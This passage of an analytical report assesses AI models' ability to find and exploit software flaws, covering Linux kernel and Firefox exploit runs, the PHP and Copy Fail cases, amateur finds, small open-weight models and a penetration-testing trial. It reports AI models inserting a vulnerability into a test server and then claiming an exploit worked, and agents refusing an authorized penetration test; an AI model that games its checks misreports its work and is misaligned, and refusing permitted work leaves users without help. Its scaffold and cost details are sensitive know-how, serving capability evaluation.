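The newer model caused a little over twice as many low-grade crashes as Opus 4.6 but wrote 90 times as many Firefox exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at those exploits, so a short test doesn't explain its low count. If the models had differed only in how thoroughly they searched, the two ratios should have been similar. Most of the improvement was in the steps between triggering a flaw and exploiting it.

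These are still partly controlled evaluations. The Firefox flaws were real, but the models already had their locations, and Mozilla had patched them in the next version. The open-source test is closer to a real search, and all ten takeovers were of fully patched programs. Ten successes in 7,000 attempts is about 0.14%, which an evaluator could easily round to zero, but an attacker can keep the attempts that worked.

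### Severity ratings and valid reports

Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports before it sent them to software makers. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98%. From this, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the remaining finds would include more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

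With 198 reports, the true figure for similar reports is probably between 84% and 93%. Selection is a bigger problem than sample size, because Anthropic sent the contractors the most severe finds that had already passed the model's own filter, which excluded most of the weak reports. If the contractors could see the model's rating before choosing their own, that would also have brought the two ratings closer together.

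The 89% figure doesn't show how many reports were valid, because the contractors worked for Anthropic and didn't maintain the software. Maintainers can be much stricter, as the curl project was with Mythos's findings. Contractors can judge what a flaw would let an attacker do, but maintainers also know what their program is meant to guarantee and how people use it.

Memory flaws are the easiest to confirm, because a standard tool detects when a program misuses memory. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real. Mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, have no equally dependable automatic check. The high confirmation rates in these audits therefore shouldn't be applied to websites, where many flaws are mistakes in logic.

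### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published the results of one large run on the kernel using GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra specialized for security work. OpenAI's announcement the next day, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set.

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how the system divided the work. Scout agents picked out promising parts of the kernel's millions of lines of code, and analyst agents searched them for suspicious logic. Other agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on a virtual machine. Exploit agents tested the confirmed flaws against modern defenses, including randomized memory layout. The system also drafted a patch for people to review.

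| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | |
| Reproduced on a virtual machine | 1,724 | 75% |
| Working exploits | 1,169 | 68% |
| Distinct privilege-escalation flaws | 948 | 81% |

About 41% of the candidates turned out to be distinct flaws that gave full control of the machine. The last drop in the table, from 1,169 to 948, probably consists mostly of flaws that reveal secret information without giving control. Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* reports 219 such leaks with a working proof of concept, close to the drop of 221.

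The counts at each stage are more informative than the final count because they include failures. Three quarters of the candidates were real flaws, meaning that the system could reproduce them. That is a far higher share than for the raw findings of Thacker and JD's hackbot, but the hackbot was testing live websites and couldn't run the software on its own machine. The kernel run also shows that AI could exploit a much larger share of the flaws it reproduced than before. Exploits worked for 68% of the reproduced flaws, whereas in the ExploitBench test that spring, Mythos Preview had fully exploited fewer than half of the browser flaws it triggered. The comparison is only rough because kernels and browsers have different defenses.

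According to Axios, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), the model used at least ten previously unknown techniques. Human researchers reviewed the findings before OpenAI reported them. The run was automatic, but its $1.2 million cost covers only the use of the model, not the reviewers' time or the work of building the system.

### The July and October runs

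OpenAI had run a similar search in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) notes that both models used the same research scaffold.

| | July, GPT-5.6 Sol | October, GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct privilege-escalation flaws | 166 | 948 |
| Cost of using the model | $513,690 | about $1.2 million |
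| Cost per flaw | $3,094 | $1,279 |

The October run found 5.7 times as many flaws but cost about 2.4 times as much. If the July run had continued at the same cost per flaw until spending reached $1.2 million, it would have found about 390. It would probably have found fewer, because the easiest flaws are found first and later runs keep finding flaws that earlier ones already found. The new model therefore accounts for an improvement of somewhere between 2.4 and 5.7 times.

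The model's skill probably caused some of the extra spending, because a system that finds more promising candidates has more to reproduce, exploit and patch. The prices of the two models may also have differed, in which case the fall in cost per flaw reflects pricing as well as skill. However, Fikar points out that developers had kept patching the kernel between the runs, so GPT-6 Cyber faced a slightly harder target.

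Expert penetration testers told Anthropic that exploits Mythos Preview had written in hours would have taken them weeks. If a kernel exploit takes an expert two weeks, the 948 in the October result would take one person nearly 40 years. That is far more than the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 definition could do in several months, but the 100-person OC4 team could do it in a year. Two weeks is only a guess, and some of the 948 may have been easy once the system had a working method.

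### What the kernel's maintainers saw

The number 948 comes from OpenAI, but outsiders can compare it with other information because kernel development is public. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already publicly discussing about a third of the flaws. The remaining 630 or so may have been new to the public. Dividing the full cost by 630 gives about $1,900 per flaw, about 50% more than the headline figure.

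If other people had independently reported 300 of the same flaws, the overlap supports the result in that those 300 were probably not artifacts of OpenAI's test machines. An attacker could still have used them until the fixes reached people's computers. OpenAI describes the maintainers as moving quickly to patch the flaws, but every fix needs a human reviewer. A patch drafted by a model saves some of the maintainers' work only if it is correct, and such patches have a mixed record.

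The number of CVEs fixed in each version of the Linux kernel provides a longer public record. TechSpot (2026) describes a graph of these numbers by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's main maintainers. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 CVEs each. The number rose to around 1,000 starting with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with version 7.2, and it could exceed 2,000 in the next version. AI tools found most of the bugs fixed in the recent releases.

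OpenAI's October run can't explain this rise. Version 7.1 was close to release in May, and new versions usually appear every nine or ten weeks, so 7.2 must have come out before October. The CVE counts are therefore largely separate evidence that AI has made it easier to find flaws in the kernel. They don't show how much of the rise came from better models rather than from more people using them.

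CVE counts are a less reliable measure of danger because the kernel's developers issue their own CVE numbers and give one to almost any fix that might affect security. According to TechSpot, the vast majority are low-priority or affect old drivers and features that few people use. Maintainers responded to some of the reports by deleting the old code, which removed dozens of flaws at once.

OpenAI's 948 flaws met a stricter standard because each had a working exploit. But an exploit that works on a test machine may fail on an ordinary server that does not load the vulnerable component. Two exploits for old Linux flaws that Anthropic explained in detail required a permission that most hardened machines turn off. A better measure of the threat would be how many of the 948 flaws can be exploited on widely used Linux versions with default settings.

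In 2026 the Linux maintainers received five to ten security reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May that the private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Attackers can exploit a flaw for longer when its report has to wait in a queue.

### The Firefox finds

GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Bot Mutiny. The model showed that 30 known issues were more serious than people had thought. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes.

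The number of flaws found in Firefox is better evidence than a laboratory's own rating, because Mozilla, the browser's maker, decided how severe the flaws were. The number is also surprisingly large, given that Anthropic's models had searched Firefox earlier the same year. If those searches had found nearly all the flaws that AI could find, a later model should have found few. Firefox may have many more flaws, or the newer model may be able to find flaws that earlier ones couldn't.

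OpenAI reported only reproducible tests for the 81 Firefox flaws, whereas for Linux it reported that the model had built exploits that gained full control. An attacker would also have to escape Firefox's sandbox. The 81 flaws are therefore strong evidence of skill at finding serious browser flaws, but weaker evidence of skill at using them to attack people.

### Gains in the field and gains on benchmarks

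The newer models did better in these audits, as evaluators would have expected from their tests, but the size of the gain was much harder to predict. On ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, according to Bot Mutiny. The benchmark score therefore rose by a factor of 1.5, while the number of kernel flaws rose by a factor of 5.7. The two figures compare slightly different pairs of models, because OpenAI ran the July search with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Cyber is specialized for security and probably stronger than Sol, so the benchmark gap between Sol and GPT-6 Cyber may be wider than 1.5.

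The Last Ones shows the same pattern for Anthropic's models. Mythos Preview completed on average only 1.4 times as many steps as Opus 4.6, but it produced 90 times as many Firefox exploits. Zero Energy instead overstates the gap between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6 Astra always did.

One likely reason is that benchmarks and real software contain different mixes of easy and hard flaws. Decades of testing have removed most of the easy flaws from operating systems. Suppose a program has 3,100 flaws in the proportions shown here, and two imaginary models find different shares of them.

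| Difficulty | Flaws in the program | Older model finds | Newer model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80 (80%) | 95 (95%) |
| Medium | 500 | 125 (25%) | 250 (50%) |
| Hard | 2,500 | 125 (5%) | 750 (30%) |
| Total | 3,100 | 330 | 1,095 |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, the older model would score 37% and the newer one 58%, a ratio of 1.6. In the real program, the newer model finds 3.3 times as many flaws. The benchmark ranks the two models correctly and measures each success rate correctly, but it understates the gap because most of the real flaws are in the category where the newer model has improved most.

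The gap can also widen because a search has several stages. In a kernel search, a model has to choose the right code, notice the flaw, reproduce it and exploit it. A model that is 55% more likely to succeed at each stage would produce 5.8 times as many exploits, because 1.55^4 ≈ 5.8. A test that starts with a known flaw covers only the last stage.

So an evaluator can't predict the next field result by multiplying an earlier one by a ratio of benchmark scores. Evaluators could make better predictions by reporting success rates separately for each level of difficulty, as Irregular's method does, and giving the most weight to the levels where the unfound flaws are likely to be. Nobody knows how unfound flaws in real software are distributed across those levels, but evaluators could estimate this from repeated audits such as OpenAI's.

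### OpenAI's Critical rating

Fortune (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra in its Critical category for hacking, making it the first OpenAI model rated that highly. The October run fits the category's criterion of zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems. However, OpenAI made both the rating and the measurement, and it probably knew of similar results when it chose the rating.

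In the July result, GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, which is certainly a critical system and fairly hardened. OpenAI rated the related model GPT-5.6 Cyber only as High. The lower rating makes sense if "many" refers to the number of systems, because all 166 flaws were in one. But thousands of products contain the Linux kernel, so the difference between one system and many is smaller for an attacker than the wording implies.

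### Zero-days at scale

RAND treats having a steady supply of zero-days as a separate ability from finding one, and in the past mainly the strongest state institutions had such a supply. The kernel runs can be used to estimate roughly how many flaws each of RAND's budgets would buy, assuming that an attacker could get the same model and scaffold and that the cost per flaw would stay the same in a smaller search.

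| Level | Budget | Flaws at July's cost | Flaws at October's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 3 | 7 |
| OC3 | $1 million | 323 | 781 |

An OC3 group could therefore buy hundreds of working exploits, which is a supply at scale. An OC2 professional could buy a few. The real numbers would be lower, since attackers have other expenses and a small search can't spread the cost of scouting over hundreds of finds. Even so, budget no longer prevents an OC3 group from having many zero-days of this kind.

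The supply of exploits would also lose value faster than it used to. If people are already publicly discussing a third of the flaws an attacker finds, many of the others will probably become public soon, because maintainers, AI companies and other attackers are searching the same code. This would be a problem for an intelligence agency that needs to keep an exploit secret for an important operation, but a criminal group may not mind if it can replace each exploit for about $1,300.

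The biggest qualification is that privilege escalation helps only an attacker who already has some access. Mythos Preview failed to build a single remote exploit for Linux, which suggests that getting this access through a software flaw was still much harder in April. The FreeBSD exploit shows that it was possible, but one remote exploit is an individual zero-day rather than a supply of them.

But prior access is sometimes easy to get. Anyone can rent a cheap account on a server shared with other customers, and stolen passwords give similar access at many companies. A large supply of kernel exploits would help attackers who can already get in but have only limited rights. RAND's row for zero-days at scale covers more than kernel exploits, so these audits support a larger increase in the OC3 score for software like Linux than for targets in general.

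### What other attackers would need

Linux, Firefox, OpenBSD and FreeBSD are open source, so access to their source code gives the laboratories no advantage over attackers. For closed-source software, Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from the compiled program and search it for vulnerabilities. They report exploits for closed-source browsers and operating systems, including ways to take full control of smartphones. But they don't report the number of attempts or the cost, so we can't tell how much harder the search is without the original source code.

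The models themselves are harder to get. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. An attacker would have to get past those restrictions or use a weaker model, and even the weaker model in OpenAI's comparison cost half a million dollars to run. These obstacles may not delay attackers for long. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 has already helped people find more than a thousand critical flaws in open-source projects, according to TechSpot.

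Attackers would also need people who can build and run the search. A specialist team designed OpenAI's system, which had several kinds of agents and many virtual machines, but Anthropic's OpenBSD search needed little more than a paragraph of instructions and a list of files. Models now also do some of the construction work. OpenAI reports that Trail of Bits engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber in June to build a large fuzzing setup in less than a day, which the firm estimates would normally take at least several weeks. Those engineers knew what to ask for and could judge the result, so their experience is better evidence of what an OC2 professional or an OC3 group could do than of what an amateur could do.

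## Vulnerabilities found with AI by outside researchers and beginners

RAND's levels rank whole operations, including the person using the model. In the laboratories' own audits, that person was usually an expert with an unreleased model and a large budget. Outside the laboratories, users range from some of the world's best hackers to a journalist who couldn't code. An estimate about OC1 users depends on what a model can do in place of expertise. A vulnerability found by the journalist comes closer to showing this than one found by the hackers, which shows what a model adds to expertise.

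### Sean Heelan's hundred runs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes an early case of an expert finding a vulnerability with AI. In 2025 he was searching by hand for vulnerabilities in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had found a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. When OpenAI released its o3 model, he used this flaw to test it.

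Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code that contained the flaw and told it to look for use-after-free flaws. He sent the same request 100 times and gave the model no tools or scaffold. He then repeated the test with about 12,000 lines, which covered every command the file server accepts.

| Model and amount of code | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
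| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

On the shorter code, o3 also reported no flaw in 66 runs and produced 28 false positives. The counts add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced two reports. Heelan reads the first two rows as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the difference between 8 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

The reports on the longer code included a flaw Heelan hadn't known about, another use-after-free. It is in the logoff code and appears only when two connections share a session. He estimates that there was about one real find for every 50 wrong ones.

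Heelan contributed a lot himself by picking the target, naming the type of flaw and recognizing the one good report among dozens of bad ones. A beginner with the same 100 reports would have had little idea which to believe. Choosing the right code also mattered, because the chance of finding the flaw at least once in 30 runs is 92% if each run succeeds 8% of the time, but only 26% if each succeeds 1% of the time.

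Some of o3's reports showed that Heelan's fix for the first flaw was inadequate, though he admits he might not have read them closely enough to notice. He concluded that o3 could make experts much more efficient but would not replace them soon.

Later models can do more of the checking, so the user no longer has to judge 50 reports by reading them. Heelan then tested systems built on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 against an unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.2 completed every exploit task and Opus 4.5 failed only two, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits*.

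### Copy Fail: one prompt and about an hour

In 2026 Theori, the security firm that came third in the DARPA contest, announced a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail, which lets any logged-in user take full control of the machine. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, reports that one small script exploits the flaw on four major versions of Linux, and that the flaw had been in the kernel since 2017. Theori says its AI system, Xint Code, found it after about an hour of scanning the kernel's cryptography code, with one prompt from the operator.

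Bugcrowd compares this with what such flaws used to cost. Zerodium, an exploit broker, offered up to $500,000 for a high-end Linux zero-day before it stopped operating publicly in early 2025. That is 50 times the budget of an OC2 operation. The hour of scanning presumably cost far less than $500,000.

But "one prompt" leaves out most of the human work. Theori's people belong to a team that has won the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference nine times, and they built Xint Code themselves. Somebody also decided to scan the cryptography code. Bugcrowd says the system may have got lucky there and would find nothing comparable in the next ten parts of the kernel. To rule this out, we would need to know how many other parts Theori scanned.

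Bugcrowd's writer, who once taught Theori's founders, confirmed that the exploit works but relied on the firm's word for the one-hour figure. The writer also thinks someone with much less experience could plausibly get useful results from the same kind of system. That seems right, because the software now contains its builders' expertise. A less skilled attacker would then need a copy of the tool, and the DARPA finalists' systems are already free to download.

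### How three teams exploited PHP

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. According to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026), humans had missed the flaws for decades, but the full history is more complicated.

In 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser found a related weakness in how PHP behaves at its memory limit. Somebody reported a seemingly harmless memory bug in 2020. In 2024 a PHP developer who was fixing a problem from an outside audit found the first signs of the root cause of one of the two flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the developers suspected an attacker could exploit it but couldn't find a way. Every fix they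 considered had serious drawbacks, and the work stalled repeatedly.

People had noticed this problem before it was found with AI, and the AI-assisted teams mainly added proof that it was dangerous. The PHP case is therefore better evidence about using AI to build exploits than about using it to find flaws.

The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet program. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, and on August 11 reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported further lines of attack on August 24.

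Calif's *php2shell* explains that the firm hadn't expected to find anything critical, because everyone had already searched PHP with AI. The PHP Foundation had helped arrange one of those searches, a scan with Claude Mythos, earlier in the year. Calif attributes its success to "asking the right questions related to Stefan's earlier findings", and Stefan Esser works with the firm. The Mythos scan may have been less thorough, so the two results aren't a fair comparison of models, but they suggest that an expert's idea of where to look helped a great deal.

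*PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) describes Wiz's part. Exploiting the flaws took a long chain of steps, which the researchers considered at the limit of what humans could practically manage. With frontier models, they developed and adapted working exploits for several applications in hours. They demonstrated takeovers of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three widely used systems for running websites. Success by three teams is harder to attribute to luck than a single find like Copy Fail, though all three teams were experts.

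Once the flaws were public, many less expert people also tried to exploit them. Ten hours later, Taylor (2026) wrote in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that the code-sharing site GitHub already held thousands of supposed exploits, none of which worked against an ordinary PHP installation. In some cases, the user's AI model had added a severe vulnerability to the test server and then reported that the exploit worked.

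This check comes from one blogger and covers only the first ten hours, whereas Wiz had weeks with the flaws. Even so, it is a rare record of many inexperienced people failing at a task that experts had completed with AI. Sabin reported that hackers could "easily" exploit the flaws, but how easy it was apparently depended on the hacker.

The PHP security team also reported that, from July 1 to the October release, it published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If each CVE came from one valid report, about one report in eight described a new vulnerability.

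Calif then found a series of flaws in Java, Oracle's programming language, which 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. It used GPT-6 Cyber and told Oracle about the flaws in October, according to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026). In November the American cybersecurity agency CISA urged companies to update every system running Java. We can't infer much about attacker level from these flaws without knowing the time, the cost or the number of failed searches, but they make it less likely that Calif was merely lucky with PHP.

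### A reporter and some engineers

Greg Otto, a reporter for the security news site CyberScoop, had no coding experience when he used two free AI models to find, test and report a vulnerability in six hours, as he describes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026).

Otto used one of them, Gemini Flash 3.8, to help choose the target. He wanted software that people used but that thousands of researchers hadn't already examined. Gemini suggested WordPress plugins, particularly those that handle files. Plugins contain more than 90% of the vulnerabilities found in WordPress. Otto chose WPIDE, which lets site administrators edit files and run code. More than 40,000 sites use it.

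Otto followed the model's instructions without knowing what many of the terms meant, and found a cross-site request forgery flaw. This kind of flaw lets an attacker make a logged-in administrator's browser submit a change the administrator didn't intend. An outside organization confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number.

CyberScoop calls the flaw critical, but an attacker would still have to trick an administrator to exploit it. It is also a well-known type of mistake, in software that gets much less scrutiny than the Linux kernel. A patient amateur might have found something similar without AI. Otto also covers security for a living, so he knew what counts as a vulnerability and where to report it.

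Choosing the target may be the most impressive part. Heelan, Theori and Calif used their own judgment to do this, while Otto relied on a free chatbot for much of it.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had a stronger result when they got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. But people who build software at an AI company can run programs, read error messages and tell when a model has gone wrong. Otto couldn't code but knew about security, and the engineers could presumably code. An ordinary amateur may lack both kinds of knowledge.

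### What this means for OC1 and OC2

The table orders the cases roughly by the user's skill. Its last column shows how little anyone has published about failures.

| Find | User | AI used | Time | Failures on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | Three expert teams | GPT-5.6 Sol (Calif) | Under two weeks (Calif) | Earlier AI searches |
| Java | Calif's experts | GPT-6 Cyber | Unknown | None |
| Copy Fail | Expert team | Xint Code | About an hour | None |
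| ksmbd | One expert | o3 | 100 runs | About 50 wrong reports per real find |
| Anthropic's overnight exploit | Engineers without security training | Mythos Preview | One night | None |
| WPIDE | Reporter who couldn't code | Two free models | Six hours | None |

Heelan is at least as skilled as the lone professional in RAND's OC2 level. He was already finding similar flaws without AI, so o3 made him faster but did not clearly raise his level. The PHP work fits within OC2's limit of several weeks, but few professionals have Esser's knowledge of PHP. These cases show AI extending what top experts can do, but they are weaker evidence that the average professional can now do the same.

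Otto stayed well within OC1's limits of several days and $1,000. His find is good evidence that an amateur can discover a real vulnerability with today's free models. The vulnerability would be useful to an attacker who doesn't care which website they break into, but not to one targeting a particular company unless that company used WPIDE.

He may also have been lucky, and a reporter who found nothing in six hours would have had much less to write about.

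For OC1, Otto's find and the fake PHP exploits suggest that task difficulty still matters a lot. With AI, a beginner can sometimes find a common mistake in a lightly checked plugin, but turning a subtle memory flaw into a reliable attack seems to have remained beyond most beginners with the models they could use in October. Mythos Preview's overnight exploit suggests that a better model might change this. Measuring how often beginners succeed would require recruiting them in advance and recording every attempt.

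### Whether small models are enough

Otto's free models were not the best available, so an attacker may not need a frontier model. Within days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a system that can run on models from different developers, so it benefits if customers believe this.

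Fort showed eight models the code containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws that Anthropic had publicized. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. After a reader objected that a model might report a flaw in any code, he also ran six of the models three times each on FreeBSD's repaired code.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Spot the FreeBSD flaw | 8 of 8 models |
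| Work out the OpenBSD flaw in full | 1 of 8 models |
| Recognize the repaired FreeBSD code as safe | 6 of 18 runs |

The smallest model to spot the FreeBSD flaw costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read). It also correctly labeled a short, dangerous-looking piece of Java code harmless, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most versions of GPT-5.4 did not. But it labeled the repaired FreeBSD code vulnerable in all three runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, got the repaired code right every time, but three runs are too few to rule out a true error rate above 50%.

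Fort concludes that no model is best at everything. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports similarly uneven results among larger models in a separate test by the security company Vidoc. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

The main objection to AISLE's test is that somebody had already done the searching. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* points out that the models received the relevant code along with context and hints. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares this to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in the haystack. Fort acknowledges that the experiments don't show small models finding and exploiting the flaws from start to finish.

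Hints can make a big difference to a model's results. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that the same model scored five times as high on CyberGym with the most context as with the least. In Heelan's test, giving o3 nearly four times as much code reduced its hits from eight to one.

Fort answers that a good scaffold can do the searching by splitting a program into pieces and giving each one to a cheap model. The price of reading the code is not an obstacle. Heelan's code came to about eight tokens per line, and at that rate a model priced at $0.11 per million tokens could read ten million lines for about $9.

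Checking the results is harder. Ten million lines of code would split into about 3,000 pieces the size of the code in Heelan's first test. If a cheap model raised false alarms as often as o3 did there, one pass would produce about 850 of them. An expert team could build software to filter them out, but an amateur would need a stronger model or somebody else's tool. That tool doesn't have to be elaborate for some flaws, since a simple file-by-file scaffold was enough for a model on local hardware in the phpIPAM test reported by PentesterLab.

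AISLE's work on whole programs is better evidence than its test on isolated code. AISLE has had more than 180 CVEs confirmed in over 30 projects since mid-2025. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three FreeBSD CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle, after the publicized flaws had been fixed. But AISLE uses a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, so its record shows that an expert team can do excellent work without Mythos, not that small models are enough.

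AISLE's test also did not require a working exploit. The FreeBSD exploit had to overcome a limit on how much data would fit in one request, and none of the small models came up with Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested alternatives, but Fort didn't test them. AISLE's research weakens the argument that only the few organizations able to afford frontier training need to worry, but mostly for finding flaws, not for exploiting them. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* overstates the result in writing that the research "demolishes" that argument.

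### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, has since provided more direct evidence with GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged the model's hacking skill similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and found that its safeguards allow help with developing exploits. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users can also remove the safety controls from a model they have downloaded.

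GLM-5.3 followed in August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares it with Anthropic's Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting known browser flaws) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview reproduce flaws equally well, but GLM-5.3 completed only about half as many exploits on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview completed 157 in the original test, with a two-hour limit. GLM-5.3 had three times as long, so if the settings were otherwise similar, it was still behind a model that Anthropic had announced four months earlier.

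Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. They were found in whole programs, so the objection to AISLE's isolated code doesn't apply in the same way. Z.ai found them with security teams in China, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, which rates 1,097 as medium to high severity, so TechSpot's description of more than a thousand "critical" flaws seems exaggerated.

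It is unclear how many of the 2,436 the maintainers would accept. If they accepted only 11%, as curl did with OSS-Scanner's reports, about 270 would remain. The real number should be higher, since most projects are probably less heavily checked than curl. The list is strong evidence that professionals can find flaws on a large scale without an American frontier model, but it isn't evidence about beginners.

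Z.ai initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model. Since GLM-5.2's weights were already public, a well-funded group with the right expertise could attempt similar training.

### How many attackers an estimate covers

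An attacker-level estimate applies to some group of people, even when the evaluator doesn't name it. If an attack requires Mythos Preview, the group consists of people Anthropic has approved and anyone who steals the model or gets into an approved account. Anthropic can watch for misuse and close accounts. If a downloadable model is enough, the group includes anyone who can pay for the computers to run it, and nobody can take the model back.

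Users' skill limits the number of possible attackers as well. AISLE's argument implies a large number only if the expertise in its system is also easy to get. A cheap model that needs an expert team mainly helps teams that were already dangerous, though it may help many more of them than a restricted model would.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 professionals and 50,000 amateurs want to break into websites. If 40% of the professionals succeed within a year with a model's help, there are 200 successful attackers. If 1% of the amateurs succeed, they add 500 more, but at 0.1% they add only 50. Whether amateurs or professionals become the larger threat depends on the amateurs' success rate, and Otto's single find is too little evidence to estimate it.

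The size of the group also changes over time. By CAISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 gave anyone who could download it in June roughly the hacking ability that Opus 4.6 offered in February. An evaluator who finds that a closed model raises its users to OC2 should therefore ask how many people have access to it today, and expect a downloadable model of similar ability within months. The ExploitGym results suggest a longer delay for exploit building.

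## Trials on live systems beside human professionals

Bug bounty rankings and beginners' published finds leave out most failed attempts. A few teams have recorded failures as well as successes by giving people or AI agents a fixed task and counting every attempt. Their results conflict on whether benchmarks overstate or understate AI's abilities.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a university network

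*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on a large university's computer science network. The network had about 8,000 machines and was in everyday use, and the university scanned it monthly for known flaws. All participants received a student account and access to the network's private sections.

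The professionals each worked about ten hours for a flat $2,000. They were a strong group, and four had found critical flaws in applications with at least 500,000 users.

The researchers built a scaffold called ARTEMIS. A supervisor model plans the work and hands tasks to sub-agents, with instructions written for each task. Another component tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and several models as supervisor. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

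A valid flaw earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find (D) and to exploit (E), each rated from 1 to 10. Participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got D − 0.2E instead of D + E. A critical flaw rated 4 for both kinds of difficulty was worth 16 points if exploited and 11.2 if not. Invalid reports earned no points but carried no penalty.

| Participant | Reports | Valid | Score | Place out of 15 |
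|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early. ARTEMIS used the same models as the two agents that refused, so the refusals depended on the scaffold and the prompt.

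The scoring formula doesn't explain the high ranking. The mixed version would still come second on severity points alone, and third on difficulty points or the number of valid reports. Luck is harder to rule out, since each version ran only once. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers also designed a second version of the scaffold after studying how one of the professionals worked. If the mixed version used that scaffold, its design drew on a competitor's methods.

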